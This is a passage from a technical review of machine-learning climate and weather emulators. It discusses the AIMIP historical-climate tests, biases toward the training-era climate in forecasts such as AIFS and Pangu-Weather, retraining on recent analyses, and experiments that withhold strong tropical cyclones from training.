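The models did best on average climate. *Introducing AIMIP* (Henn, 2026) compares each model's average map with ERA5's. Most of the learned models had smaller errors than GFDL-CM4, and the best halved the error in fields such as near-surface temperature. The errors were largest over land and sea ice, where prescribed SST doesn't constrain the temperature. They tended to grow in the test decade, when most of the models were too cold.

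To assess the response to El Niño, Henn and colleagues calculated how much temperature and rainfall change in each place per degree of warming in a patch of the central equatorial Pacific. Most of the learned models, whatever their design, were slightly closer to ERA5 than GFDL-CM4 was. MD-1.5 was somewhat worse than the rest.

The models' day-to-day variability was typically 2 to 10% too weak, with ArchesWeatherGen closest to the historical record. But rainfall varied too much from day to day over most wet regions in every model that output rainfall except DLESyM. This test used only 1979, a training year.

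The models differed most in the warming they simulated. The table combines global results from Henn and colleagues with land results from *Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era* (Baxter, Rucker and colleagues, 2026).

| Model | Warming in the training years | Warming in 2015–2024 | Complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM, NeuralGCM-HRD | Close to ERA5 | Captured | The two share one underlying simulation |
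| ArchesWeather, ArchesWeatherGen | Close to ERA5 or stronger | Captured | Land temperature jumps abruptly in the early years |
| DLESyM | Close to ERA5 globally, too weak over land | Captured | Training data run to June 2016 |
| cBottle-1.3 | Close to ERA5 | Too weak | Falls back towards its earlier average |
| ACE2.1-ERA5 | Too weak | Too weak | The original ACE2, which receives CO2, does warm |
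| MD-1.5 | Too weak, with slight cooling over land | Too weak | Monthly time step |

Land in ERA5 warmed by 0.96 K between 1981 and 2014. In 90% of the runs of physics-based models with prescribed SST, land warmed by 0.63 to 1.06 K. The corresponding range for the AIMIP models was −0.28 to 1.18 K, more than three times as wide. In the test decade, land in ACE2.1-ERA5, cBottle-1.3 and MD-1.5 was 0.85 to 1.1 K too cold.

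Part of the warming over land in the two ArchesWeather models is an artifact that happens to have the right sign. It comes from the jumps, which start in the stratosphere at random dates between 1981 and 1994. When Baxter and colleagues allowed for them, the ratio of land warming to ocean warming fell by 34% in ArchesWeather and 19% in ArchesWeatherGen. NeuralGCM has the cleanest result of the eight models.

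A model can miss a temperature trend in its own training data because the trend, like the slow wind cycles, barely affects the training loss. It amounts to only about 0.00002 K per six-hour step. A model reproduces the trend only if it has learned how the atmosphere depends on its inputs, or has found a shortcut to the same result. The training years can therefore still be used to test a multi-decade run.

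### Regional trends

A model can match the amount of global warming but place it in the wrong regions. *Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends in an AI Emulator* (Rucker, Baxter and colleagues, 2025) compares trends for 1981 to 2014 in ERA5 with those in 37 runs each of the original ACE2 and the 2.8-degree NeuralGCM. A trend counts as captured if ERA5's value falls between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the runs. The physics-based column in the table pools runs from many different models, and "hottest day" means the highest temperature of each year.

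| Trend, 1981–2014 | Physics-based models | ACE2 | NeuralGCM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arctic warming | Captured | Captured | Captured |
| Warming high above the tropics | Too strong | Captured | Captured |
| Hottest day, Western Europe | Captured | Captured | Captured |
| Hottest day, US Midwest | Too strong | Not captured | Captured |
| Hottest day, US Southwest | Captured | Too weak | Too weak |
| Drying, US Southwest | Not captured | Not captured, but closest | Not captured |
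| Drying, southern South America | Not captured | Captured | Not captured |

Arctic warming was the easiest of these, since the researchers supplied the models with the retreating sea ice. ACE2 also did best on how warming varies with height outside the tropics, although one might expect NeuralGCM's equations of motion to help there. Rucker and colleagues suggest that ACE2 may benefit from having CO2 as an input, which NeuralGCM lacks. The failures on heat and drying are mostly over dry land. A plausible cause is that neither model simulates soil moisture, but nobody has yet tested this by adding soil moisture to either model.

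The physics-based models had an advantage in this comparison because their range was wider and therefore more likely to include ERA5's trend. Their range reflects differences between models as well as internal variability, whereas each learned model's range comes from a single set of weights.

Results for wind trends were more uniform. Over Europe and the North Atlantic, average summer winds about 10 km up show a wavy pattern of alternating northward and southward trends. Baxter and colleagues measured the pattern's strength at its four main centers and found 3.70 m/s over 34 years in ERA5. The 5th-to-95th-percentile range was −0.91 to 2.22 m/s for the AIMIP models and −0.96 to 1.81 m/s for the physics-based ones, and no run reached ERA5's value. The comparison is slightly unfair to the models, because the researchers placed the four centers where ERA5's trend is strongest. However, a second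 measure that ignores the position of the waves gave nearly the same result, with only one ACE2 run exceeding ERA5. The AIMIP models produce roughly the right pattern, but too weakly, even though their training data include the full trend.

### A test decade close to the training years

If land kept warming at its 1981–2014 rate, it would be only about 0.3 K warmer in the AIMIP test decade (2015–2024) than in the last ten training years. A model can handle that with a very small extrapolation, or by treating a warm year in the 2020s much like a warm year in the 2010s. Success in the test decade is therefore little evidence that a model would perform well in a world 2 or 4 K warmer.

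Other test periods are easier still. The original ACE2 is trained on years both before and after its withheld test period, 2001 to 2010, so the test requires no extrapolation in time. DLESyM's training data overlap with the first year and a half of the AIMIP test decade, which Henn and colleagues acknowledge may give it some advantage. *Reviewer Comments on “AIMIP Phase 1”* (2026), an anonymous referee report, asks for the figures to mark DLESyM's results as not fully out-of-sample.

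Testing a model on a decade withheld from training can reveal that it has memorized its training years, as happened with cBottle-1.3. Baxter and colleagues compared its winds above the equator with the observed quasi-biennial oscillation, a roughly 28-month cycle of wind reversals that ACE2 and NeuralGCM fail to produce. Every cBottle run matched ERA5 with a correlation of 0.98 from 1980 to 2014, but the correlation fell to −0.1 in the withheld decade, 2015 to 2024.

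SST doesn't drive this oscillation, so a model that had learned only physical relationships could not have timed it correctly from SST. Most likely, each month's SST map is distinctive enough to identify the date, and cBottle learned which winds went with which map. The maps in the test years were new, and the oscillation's timing no longer matched the record. If that decade had not been withheld from training, cBottle would have looked like the only one of these models to get the oscillation right.

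### How much of the warming is in the input

In ERA5, land warmed by 0.96 K, 2.78 times as much as the ocean, so the ocean warmed by about 0.35 K. Oceans cover about 70% of the planet, so global warming was roughly 0.53 K, of which the ocean contributed 0.24 K. The modeler supplies the ocean's contribution, nearly half of the total, as input.

A warmer ocean also warms the land, because the air carries heat and moisture inland. Baxter and colleagues estimated this effect with two sets of physics-based model runs. With observed SST and observed outside influences, land warmed by 0.90 K. With the same SST but greenhouse gases and other outside influences fixed at preindustrial levels, it still warmed by 0.60 K. If land warming were 0.60 K, global average warming would be about 0.42 K, or four-fifths of the warming in ERA5. A model given observed SST could therefore reproduce most of the historical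 trend without representing any direct effect of CO2 on the atmosphere.

Because these models are given the observed ocean warming, failure to reproduce the warming trend is more informative than success. In MD-1.5 and ACE2.1-ERA5, the land warmed little in response to the ocean, which points to a serious fault. NeuralGCM's success shows that its land responds to SST about as it should, but provides almost no evidence about its response to greenhouse gases.

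In the public discussion of the paper by Henn and colleagues, a second anonymous referee calls sea surface temperature (SST) a "back-door" for human influence. In the referee's experience, SST works as well as CO2 itself as long as the two remain clearly correlated. The referee suspects that the models with almost no trend made less use of SST in training.

AIMIP's El Niño test has a similar limit. Because SST is prescribed, the test is useful for measuring how a model's atmosphere responds to El Niño, but it can't show whether the model would generate one. *A PMP-inspired Evaluation Framework for Assessing Deep-Learning Earth System Models* (Pallotta, Duan and colleagues, 2026) left out a detailed El Niño assessment of ACE2 and NeuralGCM for this reason. Both models matched the observed El Niño index with a correlation above 0.95, but prescribed SST made that match inevitable.

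### ERA5 as training data and reference

AIMIP scores learned models against ERA5, the dataset they were trained on. GFDL-CM4 was not directly tuned to ERA5, so some of its larger error may come from places where ERA5 itself is wrong. Henn and colleagues acknowledge this in their discussion, but the first referee objects that their conclusions don't reflect it, since a closer match with ERA5 is not by itself evidence of better physics. The referee is right on this point, and a factor of two in average error does not show that the learned models are twice as realistic.

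*AI Climate Emulators Reproduce Their Parents' Temperature Extremes but Lose Land Memory* (Gan Zhang, 2026) shows how far errors in the training data carry over. It compares two copies of ACE2 with the same architecture and loss function, one trained on ERA5 and the other on output from the physics-based model SHiELD. From 2001 to 2010, a period excluded from both copies' training data, SHiELD had 1.2 to 3.2 times as many hot days as ERA5, depending on the temperature threshold. The copy trained on SHiELD reproduced this excess, while the other roughly matched ERA5.

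Gan Zhang could recognize the excess as an error because he could compare it with ERA5. When ERA5 is both the training data and the reference, a model scores better if it copies ERA5's errors. And since ERA5 is partly the product of a physics-based model, Beucler and colleagues warn that the benchmarks for learned models will deteriorate if physics-based modeling does.

ERA5 is particularly unreliable for trends because the observations that go into it change over the decades. In ERA5, the air about 1.5 km above the tropical oceans becomes drier between 1981 and the late 1990s, then moister again. Physics-based models show steady moistening, and most of the AIMIP models show little trend. Part of the drying in ERA5 may be spurious, and two other reanalyses disagree with it. So it isn't clear that the AIMIP models should have reproduced ERA5's trend, even though it was in their training data.

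The dispute extends to temperature, because moist air releases heat when it rises and condenses, which warms the air high above the tropics. Physics-based models warm there almost twice as fast as ERA5, which is why ACE2 and NeuralGCM did better in Rucker and colleagues' comparison. Other observations also suggest that physics-based models overestimate this warming, so the learned models' advantage is probably partly real, but ERA5 alone isn't enough to determine how much.

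Rainfall can be checked against a better reference, the Global Precipitation Climatology Project (GPCP), which is based on observations. Pallotta and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory used it when they applied a set of tests that climate scientists have long used on physics-based models. They ran ACE2, the original NeuralGCM and two later versions that provide rainfall. NeuralGCM-precip predicts rainfall directly, while NeuralGCM-evap predicts rainfall minus evaporation, from which rainfall is derived.

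| Rainfall measure | GPCP | ACE2 | NeuralGCM-evap | NeuralGCM-precip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the average map (mm per day) | 0 | 0.80 | 2.60 | Not given |
| Correlation of the average map with GPCP | 1 | 0.93 | 0.63 | Not given |
| Geographic contrast in annual variability, relative to GPCP | 1 | 1.56 | 1.38 | 1.17 |
| Correlation of the annual variability map with GPCP | 1 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.24 |
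| Eastward relative to westward movement of month-long rain pulses in northern winter | 2.49 | 2.05 | About 2.5 | 3.52 |

Any of the three models could rank first, depending on the measure. ACE2 simulates rain in the right places but produces too much in the main tropical rain belts. NeuralGCM-precip has the most realistic contrast in annual variability, but its map looks little like the observed one. NeuralGCM-evap almost exactly matches the month-long pulses of the Madden-Julian Oscillation, despite having the worst map of average rainfall.

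The comparison may understate how well the two later NeuralGCM versions perform. They were trained on satellite rainfall data that begin in 2001, so the earlier part of the comparison falls outside their training period. Their runs also often failed, with only three NeuralGCM-evap runs and no NeuralGCM-precip runs reaching the end of 2014. But all ten of Gan Zhang's NeuralGCM-precip runs lasted from 1989 to 2019, another sign that the model's stability depends on its setup.

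For temperature and wind, ACE2 and the original NeuralGCM had errors similar to those of current physics-based models. Pallotta and colleagues used ERA5 as the reference for both variables, so the objection about shared data still applies.

### Ten years and one history

A ten-year trend is very uncertain. Suppose a straight line is fitted to n yearly temperatures with independent noise of standard deviation σ. The standard error of its slope is

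σ / √(n(n² − 1)/12)

With noise of 0.1 K, the standard error of a ten-year trend is 0.1/√82.5, or 0.011 K per year, which is 0.11 K per decade. For a 36-year trend it is 0.1/√3885, or about 0.0016 K per year, which is 0.016 K per decade. The trend over the training period is therefore about seven times as precise as the trend over the test period, although the training period is only 3.6 times as long.

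If the world is warming by 0.2 K per decade, the 95% confidence interval from ten years of such data extends about 0.25 K per decade to either side, so it includes zero. Real years are not independent, since a warm year tends to follow a warm year, and this widens the interval further. The first referee criticizes Henn and colleagues for drawing conclusions from ten annual values without confidence intervals, and asks them to add the intervals in a revised paper.

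The test decade is more useful than this suggests, partly because prescribed SST gives the model and ERA5 the same El Niño years, so much of the noise cancels when one is subtracted from the other. If the remaining noise were 0.03 K, the standard error of the difference in trend would fall to 0.03 K per decade.

Second, the average temperature of the decade is much more certain than the trend within it. If each year has noise of 0.1 K, the ten-year average has a standard error of 0.03 K. Temperatures over land are noisier, but a shortfall of 0.85 K or more is still far too large to be due to chance. The evidence that ACE2.1-ERA5, cBottle-1.3 and MD-1.5 failed to capture recent warming is therefore strong, but ranking the other models by their trends within 2015–2024 would mean very little.

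Even a longer record would be a limited test, because the world has had only one history. With the same SST, regional trends between 1981 and 2014 could have been somewhat different, so a perfect model would produce the observed trend only as one possibility among many. Under the 5–95% rule that Rucker and colleagues used, a perfect model fails 10% of the time. Over ten independent tests, its chance of failing at least one would be about 65%.

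An observed trend that lies outside all five AIMIP runs is weak evidence against a model. Even if the real outcome is statistically just like the five simulated ones, it has a one-in-three chance of being the highest or lowest of the six. With 37 runs the chance is about 5%, so the larger ensembles allow much firmer conclusions about ACE2 and NeuralGCM. A model whose runs vary widely can also pass too easily, because its range will usually include the observed trend.

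### What the standard scores leave out

AIMIP set out to cover weather phenomena and extremes as well as averages, but the published tests barely examine phenomena or extremes. The first referee points out that the size of daily fluctuations does not show how long hot spells last or how storms are organized. Other researchers can only partly test these, because the archive contains daily output only for the last three months of 1978 and all of 1979 and 2024.

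Gan Zhang found a fault of this kind by measuring how long the effects of past weather last in the models. Rain wets the soil, and wet soil keeps cooling the air by evaporation for weeks. In ERA5, the correlation between summer temperatures over land on one day and those on later days takes 11 days to fall below 0.1, but it took no more than eight in the ACE2 models he tested. NeuralGCM seemed to reproduce this summer persistence better, but all of these models lost most of the correlation between rainfall and evaporation two to four weeks later. In summer, this correlation was 17 to 23% as strong in the ACE2 models as in their training data, and 19% as strong in NeuralGCM as in ERA5.

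None of these models stores water in the soil, so past rain can barely affect later evaporation. A model with this fault can have accurate average temperatures and the right number of hot days, yet understate how much drought worsens heat waves. ERA5 is an imperfect reference for testing this, because its soil moisture and evaporation come from a land model.

Checking whether related changes occur together can reveal problems that testing a single trend would miss. As the southern summer jet stream moves toward the pole, the temperature contrast between the subtropics and Antarctica normally strengthens high in the atmosphere. Baxter and colleagues found that ACE2.1-ERA5 and ArchesWeatherGen reproduce the jet's shift but not the stronger contrast.

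The first referee also asked what AIMIP is meant to compare. The eight models differ in architecture, training method, time step and output, so their results can't show which choice caused which fault. This referee recommended major revisions, while the second considered the paper publishable without changes as a demonstration that learned models can take part in this kind of experiment. The referees disagreed less than their recommendations suggest, since the first also valued the shared protocol and data and mainly disputed how much the results prove.

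### The case for historical tests

Despite these limits, only the historical record allows a simulated climate to be compared with the real one. Tests in a much warmer world have to use physics-based models as the reference, and those models have errors too. Researchers also test physics-based models against the historical record, and the models have failed some of those tests, including on warming high above the tropics and drying in the US Southwest. It would be unreasonable to dismiss the record as a test only when a neural network passes it.

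A physics-based model that reproduces the past also solves equations that will still hold in a warmer climate, though its formulas for clouds may not. An emulator has no such independent support, so trust in it depends much more on the historical test. Passing that test is also weaker evidence for an emulator, because it was trained on the same record. Baxter and colleagues conclude that reproducing the record is necessary but not sufficient for trusting these models outside it.

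Testing against the historical record is necessary, and it has already proved useful. Before AIMIP, all that most users could know about many of these models was that they ran for decades and had small average errors. Tests under its shared protocol showed that three of the eight models missed most of the recent warming over land, and that one had apparently memorized winds it could not predict.

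Henn notes that responding correctly to new conditions may be less critical for someone who wants to sample climate risks within the training period. For example, an insurer might need thousands of plausible versions of the weather of 2010, and the historical test measures something close to that ability. For that purpose, the missing soil moisture is probably a bigger concern than the lack of CO2.

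## Forecasts biased toward the climate of the training years

Even a forecast for next week applies a model to a warmer climate than the one it learned from, because most of its training data comes from decades ago. A training set that covers 1979 to 2019 is centered on 1999, 27 years before 2026. With global warming of about 0.2 K per decade, its average year is about 0.5 K cooler than today. Several models in the comparison by Henn and colleagues failed to follow the warming in long runs, but a ten-day forecast can also drift toward the older climate.

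### Why uncertainty pulls a forecast toward the past

Because squared-error training favors the average outcome, a network's prediction moves closer to the overall mean of the training data the less its input reveals. In the simplest case, the temperature at some place varied around a mean m in the training years, with variance s². From its input, the network can estimate the coming temperature as x, with an error variance of e². The prediction ŷ with the smallest expected squared error is then

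ŷ = m + w · (x − m), where w = s²/(s² + e²)

With a perfect estimate, w is 1 and the prediction is x. With no information, w is 0 and the prediction is m. Now suppose the climate has warmed by Δ since the training years. The estimates average m + Δ, but the predictions average only m + wΔ, so they are too cold by

(1 − w) · Δ

For a training set centered 27 years ago and warming of 0.2 K per decade, Δ is 0.54 K. The cold bias can reach about 0.5 K if the input contains no information about the warming, but is about 0.1 K if w is 0.8. Land warms faster than the global average. At the ERA5 land rate for 1981 to 2014, about 0.28 K per decade, the maximum bias over land is about 0.76 K.

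A real network can do better than this because a warm sea or a high CO2 value gives it information about the decade, so its prediction can move toward the average of similar recent years. The formula also gives a warm bias in a climate colder than the training average. A model with a general cold bias would be too cold in both warmer and colder climates, so testing a model in a colder climate can distinguish the two faults.

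### Ten-day forecasts in three climates

Rackow, Koldunov and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of AI-based weather forecasts in a changing climate*, ran what appears to be the first systematic test of this kind. They used the released versions of AIFS, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather to start a ten-day forecast at noon on every day of 1955, 2023 and 2049. The starting weather for 1955, which was about 1.4 K colder than 2023, came from the early part of ERA5. For 2023 it came from ECMWF's operational analyses, the estimates of current weather from which the center starts its own forecasts. For 2049 it came from a physics-based simulation with 9 km resolution, in which that year is about 1.5 K warmer than 2023. The researchers compared each forecast with the dataset that supplied its starting weather.

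| Model | Global temperature bias, 1955 | 2023 | 2049 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIFS | 0.3 K too warm after ten days | Very small | Grows colder by 0.04 K per day |
| GraphCast | 0.3 K too warm after ten days | Very small | Near zero, because errors over land and ocean cancel |
| Pangu-Weather | Grows colder by 0.03 K per day | Grows colder by 0.03 K per day | Grows colder by 0.07 K per day |

AIFS behaves as the formula predicts, with a warm bias in the colder climate of 1955 and a cold bias in the warmer climate of 2049. Its training years were very roughly 0.5 K colder than 2023, so 1955 is about 0.9 K below the training average and 2049 about 2 K above it. Over ten days, AIFS forecasts drift toward that average, closing about a third of the gap for 1955 and a fifth for 2049. In 2023, a fifth of the 0.5 K gap would be 0.1 K, which is easy to miss. The developers of AIFS and GraphCast had also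 fine-tuned the models (trained them briefly on further data) using years between 2016 and 2021, which should have narrowed the gap.

Over land, all three models cooled in 2049 in a pattern much like the simulated temperature difference between 2049 and 2023. The match includes regional details in the Americas, southern Africa and Asia. But single years also contain chance anomalies, which a forecast loses as it relaxes toward the average, so the match doesn't isolate the effect of warming. The Weddell Sea off Antarctica is a clearer case. The simulation had lost much of the sea ice there by 2049, and all three models cooled the air strongly. None of them receives sea ice as an input, so they returned to the temperatures typical of an ice-covered sea.

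GraphCast's average bias in 2049 is small because a cold bias over land offsets a strong warm bias over the tropical oceans. A bias toward the cooler climate of the training years can't explain the warm bias, and Rackow and colleagues do not know why GraphCast differs from AIFS, which has a similar design.

The forecasts were still useful in all three climates, and the typical error in 2049 was comparable to that in 2023. Rackow and colleagues infer that weather dynamics over a few days change little as the climate warms. Their warm test may have been slightly too easy for AIFS and GraphCast, because the simulation came from a version of the ECMWF model that also produces the analyses used to fine-tune both models. But the cold bias doesn't seem to come from switching datasets. When Rackow and colleagues took all their starting weather from the simulation, using years such as 2020, 2025 and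 2049, a strong cold bias appeared only in 2049.

### Winters that resemble earlier decades

Landsberg and Barnes (2025), in *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate*, looked for the same bias in two models' forecasts of recent weather. Pangu-Weather was trained on data from 1979 to 2017, and the second version of NVIDIA's FourCastNet, which uses the SFNO architecture, was trained on data from 1979 to 2015. The study examined land temperatures, excluding Greenland and Antarctica, in the five northern winters from December 2020 to February 2025, about 25 years after the midpoints of the training periods. It focused on land and winter because land temperatures and northern cold extremes have warmed faster than the global average.

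| Bias relative to ERA5 | FourCastNet 2 | Pangu-Weather |
|---|---|---|
| Average, two days ahead | −0.35 K | −0.26 K |
| Average, nine days ahead | −0.45 K | −0.07 K |
| Hottest tenth of temperatures, nine days ahead | −0.91 K | −0.34 K |
| Coldest tenth of temperatures, nine days ahead | Close to zero | +0.12 K |

Landsberg and Barnes also searched ERA5 for the five-year period that best matched the forecasts. The best match was typically 15 to 20 years earlier than the forecast winters, and 20 to 25 years earlier in the eastern United States. This fits the average bias of FourCastNet 2, since land takes about 16 years to warm by 0.45 K at the rate above. It doesn't fit the average bias of Pangu-Weather at nine days, which is 0.07 K, or only two or three years of warming. A likely reason is that Landsberg and Barnes matched each place separately and then averaged the dates. Pangu-Weather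 was not too cold in Asia, and errors of opposite sign cancel in an average temperature. They cancel less well in an average date, because a forecast that is too warm can't be matched to years that haven't happened yet. The range of 15 to 20 years is therefore a fairly loose measure of the bias.

The control was a persistence forecast, which uses today's temperature as the prediction for nine days later. It matched the correct period almost perfectly, but about 90% of its days are also in the reference, so a close match was almost inevitable. A physics-based forecast from the same starting weather would have been a stricter control.

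Both weather models had their largest cold bias at the highest temperatures. Landsberg and Barnes point to a shortage of hot examples in the training data. Temperatures cold enough to fall in the coldest tenth of 2020–2025 are two to three times as common in those data as temperatures hot enough to fall in the hottest tenth.

Ordinary blurring probably contributes too. A nine-day forecast that moves toward the average makes hot days too cool and cold days too warm, even in an unchanging climate. If this effect is equally strong in both tails and a general cold bias shifts both by the same amount, half the difference between the errors in the two tails gives the blurring, and their average gives the cold bias. For FourCastNet 2, this yields about 0.45 K of each, and the cold bias equals the model's average bias in the table. For Pangu-Weather, it yields 0.23 K of blurring and 0.11 K of cold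 bias. On this rough calculation, at least half of the error on the hottest days could occur without any warming.

Landsberg and Barnes tested ACE2 differently, letting it run freely from 1940 to 2020 in five simulations. They examined 1996 to 2010, which its developers had withheld from training. Simulated winter land temperatures were 0.35 K too low on average and again resembled those of 15 to 20 years earlier, or about 30 years earlier in the eastern United States. Unlike the weather models, ACE2 had a larger bias at the coldest temperatures than at the hottest.

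This difference follows the pattern of past warming. From 1940–1979 to 1980–2022, winters warmed fastest over North America, Europe and Russia, where ACE2 is coldest relative to ERA5. Over much of the Northern Hemisphere, the coldest winter temperatures rose more than the warmest. Summers warmed less, and ACE2's bias is smaller then. The shorter training periods of Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet 2 do not contain the same contrast between cold and warm temperatures.

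A lack of warm examples can't fully explain ACE2's bias, because its training data include most years from 2011 to 2022, which were warmer than the test period. But 56 of its 67 training years are from before 1996, and the average one is around 1975. ACE2 receives both SST and CO2, which carry plenty of information about the decade, but it apparently makes too little use of it. A constant cold bias in northern winters could produce similar errors, though. The early part of the same runs could distinguish the two explanations, because a pull toward 1975 would make the 1940s and 1950s too warm, while a constant bias would make them too cold. Landsberg and Barnes report only the later period.

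### Other causes of a cold bias

Pangu-Weather cooled at the same rate in 1955 as in 2023, so at least part of its drift is unrelated to warming. Pantiukhin and colleagues provide stronger evidence. They edited model weights to reduce a cold bias in 60-day forecasts that started between 1979 and 1987, when the climate was colder than the training data's average. A pull toward that average would have made those forecasts too warm.

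The more likely cause is blurring. Pantiukhin and colleagues started Pangu-Weather from either its own forecast or the ERA5 state for the same date, and it cooled more over the following day when started from its own forecast. By the tenth day, its temperature maps had lost fine detail. Starting the model from smoothed ERA5 fields reproduced most of the extra cooling. An experiment in *Emerging AI-based weather prediction models as downscaling tools* (2024) also produced cooler forecasts from smoothed starting fields, mainly through uniform cooling over the ocean. Rackow and colleagues likewise found that most of Pangu-Weather's constant cooling occurred over the ocean. If blurring accounts for 0.03 K per day in 2049, the remainder is 0.04 K per day, the same as for AIFS.

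Differences between datasets can also look like a climate bias. Landsberg and Barnes used forecasts that started from analyses by NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, but compared them with ERA5, so any temperature difference between the two datasets counts as forecast error. This might explain why Pangu-Weather's cold bias shrinks between the second and ninth days, when a drift toward the past climate should make it grow. Most of FourCastNet 2's bias also appears within the first two days.

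Such mismatches can have large effects. When ECMWF upgraded its physics-based model to Cycle 50r1, its analyses, which estimate the starting weather for forecasts, also changed. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that starting the first version of AIFS from the new analyses raised its errors in near-surface temperature by up to 20%, even though the climate was the same.

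AIFS provides the best evidence of a bias toward the training climate, because its forecasts are too warm in a colder climate and too cold in a warmer one. The cold winters forecast by Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet 2 are consistent with such a bias but don't establish it.

### Restarting and retraining

Weather forecasts drift less toward the training climate than free runs do because they restart often. Each new forecast begins from recent observations, which include the present warmth of the air, land and sea, so the errors of the previous forecast do not carry over. ECMWF starts a new AIFS forecast four times a day. Google's WeatherNext 3 (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026, *WeatherNext 3*) produces one every hour, using satellite images that are about an hour old.

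Suppose a model drifts toward its training climate, closing a fifth of the remaining gap every ten days, as AIFS roughly did in forecasts for 2049. If the present climate is 0.5 K warmer than the training climate, the forecast is 0.1 K too cold on the tenth day. In a free run with nothing to keep the model in the present climate, only about a tenth of the 0.5 K would remain after 100 days, and practically nothing after a year. Prescribed SST prevents much of this drift in climate runs, though land temperatures can still lag behind, as they did in ACE2.

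The effect also depends on the variable. *A Station-Based Evaluation of Machine Learning-based Weather Forecasting Models in Northern Norway* (Chen, Uebbing and colleagues, 2026) checked wind forecasts up to three days ahead at 12 weather stations from 2016 to 2022. It found no clear decline in the performance of GraphCast or FourCastNet 3 after the training years. Wind speed has no trend comparable to the warming in temperature, so this result is little evidence for or against a cold bias.

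Forecasting centers can also retrain their models on recent years, and several now do. The model card for ECMWF's *AIFS ENS v2*, the ensemble version in operation since 12 May 2026, lists 300,000 training steps on ERA5 for 1979 to 2022, followed by 7,900 on analyses for 2018 to 2024. Training takes about a week on 32 graphics processors. The later data are centered on 2021, when the climate was only about 0.1 K cooler than in 2026, but they account for less than 3% of the training steps. Rasp and colleagues trained the operational WeatherNext 3 on data up to 30 June 2026. They also extended the training data back from 1979 to 1959, which makes the average training year older, but the atmospheric data on the finest grid begin in 2016.

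Other weather centers have fine-tuned GraphCast on their own analyses. The first operational version of NOAA's model, AIGFS, dates from December 2025, according to NOAA's *Change Log*. *Efficient fine-tuning of 37-level GraphCast with the Canadian global deterministic analysis* (Subich, 2024) reports that two and a half years of analyses from Canada's weather service, from July 2019 to December 2021, were enough for the fine-tuned model to outperform both the original GraphCast and the service's physics-based forecast.

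This retraining is usually meant mainly to match the data that forecasts start from. *AIFS-SUBS* (2026), on an ECMWF model for forecasts several weeks ahead, describes the switch from ERA5 to operational analyses as a possible distribution shift in itself, since they differ in model version and resolution (about 31 and 9 km). Retraining can also match the model better to the present climate, which Hahner and colleagues give as a reason for fine-tuning on recent years, along with the better and denser observations.

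Chantry, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1*, had only five months of trial analyses from the new Cycle 50r1 for fine-tuning. When they used these alone, the network either overfitted or learned too little, so they added older operational analyses. Near-surface temperature errors in parts of the Arctic were still 30% larger than those of the previous AIFS with the previous analyses. The new cycle represents snow on sea ice differently, and the network had not fully learned the resulting temperatures.

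In *Hybrid weather prediction using spectral nudging toward machine-learning forecasts*, Polichtchouk, Clare and colleagues (2026) steered ECMWF's physics-based model toward the large-scale forecasts of a special version of AIFS and tested it on dates from June 2024 to February 2026. Fine-tuning AIFS on data from 2016 to 2023 instead of 2016 to 2020 improved forecast skill by up to 10%, and they recommend retraining periodically. Besides being more recent, the three extra years added 60% more fine-tuning data and included analyses from newer model versions, so a closer match to the current climate may explain only part of the gain.

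## Forecasting extremes stronger than any in the training data

Retraining on recent years moves a model's average towards the present climate, but it can't provide examples of weather that hasn't happened yet. An event with a 1% chance each year has a 69% chance of not occurring in a given 37-year period, such as the ERA5 years 1979 to 2015. Climate scientists use the term "gray swan" for an event that is physically possible but missing from the record.

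Warming makes such extremes more common, and the rarest ones increase by the largest factor. Suppose daily temperatures follow a bell curve and the climate warms by half a standard deviation. Days more than three standard deviations above the old average become 4.6 times as frequent, and days more than four above it become 7.3 times as frequent.

Heat records already outnumber cold records. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) took the highest and lowest ERA5 temperatures from 1979 to 2017 for each land point and calendar month, then counted how often temperatures in 2020 went beyond them. They found 162,751 heat records and 32,991 cold records. The two numbers should be roughly equal in an unchanging climate. The imbalance was smaller in ECMWF's operational analyses, which have a finer grid, with 170,136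 heat records and 109,155 cold records.

Though numerous, these heat records make up only about one in 1,100 of the places and times in that comparison. If a model's root-mean-square error were 5 K on the records and 2 K everywhere else, its overall error would be 2.005 K. A model can therefore have an excellent global score even if it forecasts poorly on record-hot days, when people most need a forecast.

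### Training without the strongest storms

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, created gray swans artificially by removing strong storms from the training data. They trained the original FourCastNet, which takes little compute to train, on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015. For the main network, they removed every moment when the pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hPa. This removed nearly all cyclones of Category 3 and above, and a quarter of the data. For a control network, they removed a quarter of the data at random but kept the strong storms.

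The researchers tested the networks on the 20 cyclones that reached Category 5 between 2018 and 2023. They counted a cyclone as Category 5 if its central pressure in ERA5 was below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours. They trained each network five times from different random weights and started each forecast from 51 slightly different states, which gave 5,100 forecasts per network in each main test.

| Removed from the training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
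|---|---|
| Nothing | Intensify much as in ERA5, but somewhat too weakly |
| A quarter of the data at random, keeping strong cyclones | About the same |
| Strong cyclones everywhere | Pressure barely falls below 980 hPa |
| Strong cyclones in the western Pacific only | Many storms there fall well below 970 hPa |
| Strong cyclones in the North Atlantic only | Many storms there fall well below 970 hPa |

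When a forecast started while the storm was still weak, the network trained without strong cyclones strengthened the storm for about a day and then nearly stopped strengthening it. When the storm was already stronger than anything in the tropical training data, the network weakened it. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because those runs were about to become numerically unstable. Underpredicting storms in this way is especially dangerous for forecasters because the network predicts a moderate storm and gives no sign that anything is wrong. Its scores for global and tropical weather, cyclone tracks and weaker cyclones were about as good as those of the network trained on all the data.

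This network's training data included many winter storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hPa, but those storms draw their energy from temperature contrasts, whereas tropical cyclones draw it from condensing water vapor. The two types of storm also differ in how wind relates to pressure. Strong tropical cyclones from another ocean were much more useful as training examples. For three of the 13 western Pacific storms, the network trained without strong cyclones from that ocean did about as well as the one trained on the full dataset.

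A missing physical law doesn't explain the failure either. In a real cyclone, above the lowest kilometer or so, the pressure force balances the forces due to the curved path of the wind and the Earth's rotation:

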